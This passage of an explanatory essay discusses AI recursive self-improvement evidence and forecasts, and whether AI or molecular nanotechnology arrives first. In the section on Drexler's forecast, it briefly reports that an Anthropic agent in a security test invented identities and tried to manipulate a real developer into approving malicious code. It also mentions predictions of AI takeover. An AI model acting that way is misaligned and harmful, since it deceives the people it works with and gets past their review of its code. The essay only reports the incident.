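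The measure is log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. Testers do this for every piece of a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, so it typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

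In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores, excluding the score for an internal model. The score fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. A series of models that started at 0.76 and improved at the 2026 rate would reach 0.70 in under five months.

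The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although later training greatly improved the finished models. The sevenfold speedup in pretraining at OpenAI is therefore compatible with METR's finding that overall progress at Anthropic was only twice as fast.

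The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that but considers it possible, because the sample is small and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The chart also omits the computing power used in training, which Raschka wanted to see plotted against the same scores. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs, let alone whether AI found the methods. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027, which suggests he thinks most of the effect is still to come.

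### Why Google found no speed-up

In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

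Google and Anthropic could both be right. They use different indexes, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that the choice of models and method alone can produce results from 1.1 to 2.9. They may also have automated different parts of the work, since code changes and research tasks differ.

A modest speed-up is also hard to detect. METR's lower limit of 1.5 is about a fifth below its central estimate of 1.9. If Google had equally noisy data and a true speed-up of 1.2, its interval would extend down to about 0.95, and a careful analyst would report no significant change even though progress was 20% faster.

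On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the index covers an earlier period, and models may have begun to help more in the weeks between. Alternatively, Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for any use of AI in building AI.

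### One invention or thousands?

If AI research becomes self-accelerating, it matters whether its gains come from rare big ideas or a steady supply of small ones, and past progress gives some indication. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain by removing well-known innovations from small models and measuring how much worse the models became.

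The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested explained less than a factor of 10. Others in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The team traced much of the rest to innovations whose benefit grows with scale. The most important was the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all leading models use. Suppose an invention halves the computation a small model needs, and this factor of 2 doubles with every hundredfold increase in computing power. At a million times the computing power, the invention cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16. With such effects included, the team could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from replacing an older design with the transformer.

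This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few deep insights matter more than all the rest, with a qualification Hanson might have liked. The transformer became so valuable only because companies spent the following years building enormous computers. When Google published it, nobody could have seen its full value by testing it on a small model.

The finding also affects estimates of r. A factor of 22,000 is about 14.4 doublings, while a factor of 100 is about 6.6. If an estimate of r = 1.2 relied on the larger figure, and only the smaller part came from ideas that work at any size, the corrected value would be about 0.55, well below the threshold. That is probably too pessimistic, because a laboratory that already has huge computers would benefit at once from a new invention like the transformer. But part of the past progress came from old ideas becoming more valuable as computers grew, and that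 part would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

It also gives some support to the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models. AI researchers who could run only small experiments might test an advance as important as the transformer and discard it.

### Drexler's other forecast

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expected companies to automate AI development one task at a time, as they automate other work. One system would prepare data, another would search for better designs, and others would test the results. Each would be a service with a limited job. Together, these services could improve AI faster and faster, and even provide superhuman abilities, although none of them would rewrite itself or have plans of its own.

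Anthropic's list of 542 task categories shows a similar pattern. AI took over different parts of the work to different degrees, and no single improvement stands out as the one that closed the loop.

Drexler emphasised specialised systems, but today one general model, running in many copies, does most of these jobs. A better model therefore improves almost every service at once, so the feedback is tighter than it would be with separate tools. The copies also don't always keep to a limited job. Axios reported that during one security test, an Anthropic agent invented identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code.

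### Who thinks it has begun

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase implies that the process has begun but the steep part is still ahead, which is more cautious than Altman's and Musk's declarations that we are already in the singularity. In August, Hassabis handed over daily management of the laboratory to concentrate on the future of human-level AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". Jeff Dean left his job as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which plans to apply its automated research system first to its own AI designs.

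These people know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have companies to promote. Some of the strongest statements since METR's report come from researchers outside the laboratories. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement seems much closer than people had believed, and calls for an almost immediate halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and said that AI might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but warns against treating it as the expected outcome.

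Marcus still rejects the claim that a Singularity has arrived. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Their argument is about effects on society, and it is less useful for predicting what the laboratories will do, which adopt their own tools within days.

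The forecasts are now specific enough that they could soon be proved wrong. Lifland and colleagues all expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will have AI systems so good at research that it would rather lose all its human researchers than lose those systems. One of their simplest calculations gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty, even if progress does not speed up. Mowshowitz gives the 2027 forecast somewhat less than an even chance.

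## Which comes first, and whether each needs the other

If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will be doing the most important work in AI research in 2027, while the best mechanosynthesis will still be placing carbon atoms two at a time. Twenty years ago the order looked much less certain. Some writers expected the two technologies to arrive together, and some thought developing them in the wrong order could lead to war.

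### Kurzweil's overlapping revolutions

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He considered robotics the most important, and by it he mainly meant strong AI, his term for machines at least as intelligent as people. Most of the dates he predicted are now close enough to check.

| Forecast in 2005 | Date | Position in late 2026 |
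|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer matches the brain's raw computing power | 2010 | Reached in 2011, by his estimate of the brain |
| Personal computer does the same | 2020 | Tens to hundreds of times too slow in 2020 |
| Nanobots scan living brains from inside | 2020s | Nobody has built one |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | mid-2020s | Very capable AI, but not a model of the brain |
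| Computers pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person | by 2029 | Chatbots have passed short versions |
| Singularity | 2045 | |

Kurzweil's predictions about AI were much more accurate than his predictions about nanotechnology, even though he expected AI to depend on nanotechnology in two ways. He expected carbon nanotube circuits to replace ordinary chips when those stopped improving. He also expected nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, to map the brain so that programmers could copy its methods. Developers instead connected huge numbers of silicon chips and trained neural networks on text, and AI arrived roughly when he predicted without either technology.

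Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, separates AI and nanotechnology more clearly. According to a review in Business Standard, he now expects AI to beat every human at every skill by 2029, and nanobots to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s. He told Science Friday that he first gave the 2029 date in 1999. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he now expects the Singularity some time in the 2040s, though Penguin's summary of the book still gives 2045.

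### Nordmann's objection to exponential curves

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubted that technology as a whole was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived until the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, apart from computing. He accepted Moore's law for chips, but complained that believers in the Singularity apply its curve to biology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind, where nobody has shown that it fits.

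One of Nordmann's examples was the brain-computer interface. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann considered this unrealistic because users had to concentrate so hard to send each bit.

In this example, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Growth from 2 to 40 bits in four years is a doubling every 11 months, which would reach the speed of speech by about 2013. A straight line through the same two points gives 22 letters a minute in 2020. In 2023, two Californian teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Progress was therefore slower than the exponential curve predicted, but Nordmann was still too pessimistic. Researchers got round the problem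 of concentration by using machine learning to decode the brain's signals to the speech muscles.

His objection weakens forecasts of nanotechnology more than forecasts of AI. Researchers have measured computing power for decades and AI's performance on tests for years, so they at least have a trend to extend. They have no such trend for assemblers because there is no series of improving assemblers to measure. Forecasts that use Moore's law to date assemblers rely on a trend in a different technology.

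Nordmann also suggested that such forecasts survive because the engineer, the physiologist and the cognitive scientist in a joint project can't check one another's claims, so each takes the others' on trust. The explanation applies especially well to forecasts that combine AI with nanotechnology, since few people are experts in both.

### A decade each

In about 2009, J. Storrs Hall wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* that he intuitively expected real AI in about a decade and real nanotechnology a decade after that, or about 2019 and 2029. He got the order right, but his date for AI was a few years early, and a working nanofactory by 2029 now looks very unlikely.

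Drexler predicted that automated design would make it possible to build systems too complex for human designers. Hall pointed out that this had come true so completely that people had stopped noticing. By 2009 nobody could have designed a modern chip with pencil and paper. In the 1990s Hall wrote a program that designed microprocessors from a list of the instructions they had to carry out. People stopped calling this kind of software AI once it worked and began calling it design automation.

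He also thought the two fields had gone wrong in the same way. Each began with a bold aim, attracted funding, and then filled with people working on short-term applications. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a later paper on why the assembler is overdue, attributes the delay partly to a general loss of ability to carry out huge projects, and adds that Drexler underestimated the basic science. If the main cause is lack of effort, a large programme could still bring nanotechnology forward quickly, but this would be harder if the main cause is missing science.

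### If nanotechnology had come first

In January 1999, Yudkowsky discussed on a mailing list what would happen if automated engineering arrived well before nanotechnology. Another member, Billy Brown, had called this case "Nanotech Doomsday", presumably because a full set of weapon designs would be ready for the first assembler. Yudkowsky thought primitive nanotechnology would be worse, because several countries would compete and fight with half-finished weapons. If nanotechnology arrived complete, he thought, the winner could take over the world "without much fuss". He expected it to start primitive.

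By July 2000 Yudkowsky had worked out what primitive nanotechnology might look like at first. Engineers would have to assemble anything complicated by hand and watch for errors. The products would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, so at first only computers would be worth making, and prices would fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, a material that starts at a million dollars a gram takes nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram. The economy would have time to adjust, but armies would benefit much sooner. He expected automated diamond production to lead to better fighter jets, and mass-produced nuclear weapons to follow soon after.

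He was then trying to build AI himself, and he worried that governments would classify the new computers as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers. He hoped that superhuman AI would arrive in time to deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. He now considers AI the greater danger, but he still expects whichever side has nanotechnology to win.

Other people interested in catastrophic risk also worried about nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

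| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants rated the two technologies equally likely to cause extinction. They thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to kill everyone, so grey goo was not their main concern. They gave the same probability to AI killing a billion people as to AI killing everyone, which suggests they thought an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. The poll was informal and had no question about which technology would come first.

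Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that the order affects the total risk. A superintelligence that people controlled could protect them from dangerous nanotechnology, and from natural hazards such as asteroids, which he considered comparatively small risks. Nanotechnology would offer no similar protection against superintelligence. People would therefore face both great dangers in succession if nanotechnology came first, but only the danger from superintelligence if AI came first.

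Using the survey's figure of 5% for each technology, the chance of extinction is 5% if AI comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, both risks remain, and the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10%. This could be a reason to develop AI sooner, even if it is the more dangerous technology.

Bostrom saw the weakness in this argument, which is that AI might become safer if people had longer to prepare. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% today and the risk from nanotechnology is 5%. Developing nanotechnology first is then safer overall if the extra time cuts the risk from AI to below about 16%. Many people who work on AI safety would expect an extra decade or two to reduce it further than that. But nanotechnology might not provide the extra time, because it would make much faster computers possible, which could bring AI forward.

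A reader's question about *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, an essay on a program for designing molecular machines, gives another reason to welcome early nanotechnology. If a superintelligent AI would work out nanotechnology anyway, progress before the AI arrives helps people far more than it helps the AI. This is a fair point as long as people don't use the nanotechnology against one another first, which was Yudkowsky's fear in 1999.

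### The argument from biology

Most people who expect a Singularity now think AI will come first and then invent nanotechnology. Cotra, for example, thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft in "a year or two". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this prediction and divides the reasoning behind it into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant workers could then build these technologies within a couple of years, which Epoch AI complains almost nobody has checked.

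Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to a detailed case. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue from biology:

1. Molecular machines already exist and work fast. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo around inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Algae are solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day.
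2. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can make other things, including the hard mineral in bone and the lignin that stiffens wood.
3. Evolution is a poor designer, so living things are far from the best possible machines.
4. Proteins hold their shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, so better materials are available.
5. A clever enough designer could therefore use ribosomes to make protein tools, and use those to make smaller and tougher tools that place molecules directly.

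They support the third step with arithmetic. A mutation that increases an animal's reproductive success by 3%, a large improvement, has only a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. (They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but the formula that produces their first figure gives 921.) Evolution is also unlikely to produce anything that needs several changes at once. If five genes are useful only in combination, and each occurs in one animal in ten, only one animal in 100,000 has all five.

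Yudkowsky and Soares describe Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell to show how much room there is for improvement. The cell would store oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres in a diamond or sapphire-like shell and deliver 236 times as much as a natural cell of the same volume. Someone with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this particular design might fail.

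The argument shows convincingly that biology is not the limit. It is weaker on whether ribosomes could lead to machines that build with diamond. Natural examples show that soft machines work in water, as Jones said, but no natural machine builds with diamond by positioning molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that evolution would not have found one, since half a robot arm is useless to a cell. That is a good reason not to count the lack of a natural example as evidence against such a machine, but it isn't evidence that one could be built.

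They are least certain about timing. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology, because the task seems to be mostly thinking and the testing need not take very long. They say their wider argument doesn't depend on this guess, and the book's takeover scenario leaves nanotechnology out.

### When thinking is free

Kurzweil wrote that if scientists became a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. The calculation assumes that scientists spend all their time thinking.

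If experiments take up 10% of a project, even instant thinking makes it only ten times faster. In general, if thinking makes up a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
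| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

In the middle row, going from a thousandfold speed-up to infinite speed gains almost nothing.

In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limit but argue that thinking can also reduce the experimentation needed. A good thinker may find the answer in old data or devise a quicker test. It can run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test, or combine several questions in a single experiment and separate the results afterwards. It can also build a device that works whichever theory is true, as the designers of the first GPS satellites did by allowing the clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction.

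These methods can make a large difference. A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and twelve one-month experiments. Instant thinking cuts it to one year, making it ten times faster. If better reasoning also makes half the experiments unnecessary, and the other six can run three at a time, the project takes two months, making it 60 times faster. But experiments can run at the same time only if none of them depends on another's result, and the project can never take less time than its slowest essential test.

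Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They write that eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data, by measuring how the Sun bends starlight during the eclipse of 1919. Careful thinkers didn't have to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury that Newton's could not. The eight years run from Einstein's 1911 prediction, which was only half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 by thinking, without any measurement of starlight, which makes the example stronger than they suggest. But the error also weakens their example, because one of the best physicists in history had the wrong number for four years, and anyone who had built a machine that relied on it would have had problems.

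Their other example, the Human Genome Project, is weaker. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods, and the project came in $300 million under its $3 billion budget. This shows that people can speed up a bottleneck once they work on it. But developing those methods took most of the time, so the project still took 13 years instead of the planned 15.

### Ten months with diamond

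The closest thing to a test case is the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle started in the early 2000s. Its members designed molecular tools on computers and simulated how they would place carbon on diamond. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Only one experimental group, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined them.

Moriarty's group spent ten months trying to see the atoms on a diamond surface and got a few blurred images. Diamond is so hard that it easily damages the end of a microscope's tip, a problem that had little to do with the simulated tools. The researchers had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon because they could usually restore the tip there with a voltage pulse or a gentle push.

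A better thinker with access to everything known about microscope tips might have chosen silicon at the start and saved the ten months. Foreseeing every later obstacle would have been much harder, because the simulations are unreliable. Chemists can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly only for very small systems, so they use approximations, and even those can take a supercomputer days or weeks. In one simulation of a germanium-based tool, the carbon failed to stay on the diamond four times out of five, but in a later, more detailed simulation it stayed every time. CBN's calculations for its own tool pointed slightly the wrong way.

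Such difficulties don't prove that a much more capable AI would fail. No fast exact method is known for the general problem of predicting how a protein folds, and many people took this as a bad sign. AlphaFold then predicted the shapes of most natural proteins without solving the general problem. Mechanosynthesis might have a similar shortcut.

AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. CBN's three sets of experiments total about 540 attempts at a handful of reactions. An AI could generate more data by simulation, but it would also learn the simulation's mistakes. It would probably need many real experiments before it could start doing without them.

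In 2023 Moriarty still thought Yudkowsky's self-copying nanomachines were a very long way off, partly because nobody could routinely pick up an atom with a microscope tip and put it down again. CBN has since shown each step separately, picking up hydrogen and putting down carbon, so that reason is weaker now.

### What AI has already contributed

Drexler's original route to the assembler began with designed proteins, and it made little progress for decades because they were so hard to design. Drexler (2024), in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, says that AlphaFold and later programs have removed this obstacle. The later programs include diffusion models, which generate new protein shapes much as other models generate pictures. He admits that a long chain of developments remains, with several generations of materials and devices after the proteins. He expects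 design to be the bottleneck at each stage and AI to set the pace.

In February 2025, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that, with the help of AI, it had designed enzymes from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps. This is relevant to Drexler's route because his first machines would be proteins that make chosen chemical changes. These enzymes are still far from a protein that carries a part to a chosen place.

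Automated laboratories address the experimental bottleneck more directly. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory, in six rounds, and had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. At about 6,000 reactions a round, the AI replaced a long series of tests with a few large batches, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggested. The method suits reactions that robots can run in thousands of tiny wells, but CBN's microscope makes one structure at a time, at 4 kelvin.

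It is unclear how much AI has contributed to mechanosynthesis itself. Moriarty has suggested uses such as recognising good images, preparing tips and positioning atoms. Much of CBN's procedure is repetitive, so software that carried it out reliably could run day and night. An AI could also search for better tool molecules, but chemists would still have to make and test each promising one.

### How long an army of AIs would need

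Epoch AI proposes making such forecasts less vague by choosing one technology, defining it exactly, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need. The closest public example it could find is Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that could double within weeks.

Similar calculations have correctly predicted what was possible. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take one there and gunpowder could not. Epoch AI concedes that it picked successful examples. The examples also provide little evidence about timing, which is what matters for the claim that AI would need only a year or two.

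Laboratory work could delay the first nanofactory by years even if AIs did all the thinking instantly. As a rough estimate, suppose that five generations of tools separate today's designed proteins from the first nanofactory. If each generation needs a year of laboratory work, the nanofactory takes five years. If each new set of tools halves the laboratory time for the next, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months, or just under two years. If the first generation takes three years instead, the total with the same halving is nearly six years.

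A year or two is possible, but only if there are few generations, the first is quick and the later ones are much quicker. Drexler's argument that small machines work fast supports the last condition. The first generation is the hardest to speed up, because AIs would have to build it with today's equipment, and it is also the stage with the most evidence of slow progress.

AI has needed nanotechnology much less than Kurzweil expected. It might still need nanotechnology later, if faster software alone cannot keep AI research accelerating and a shortage of chips becomes the limit. Molecular manufacturing could then supply far better computers, but AIs would have to invent it with the chips they already had. Robots might end the shortage first by building ordinary chip factories. Drexler himself now calls AI "pivotal" and physical technologies "secondary." He thinks that advances in robotics,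 production and automated research lead in the same direction as nanotechnology and have broadly similar consequences.
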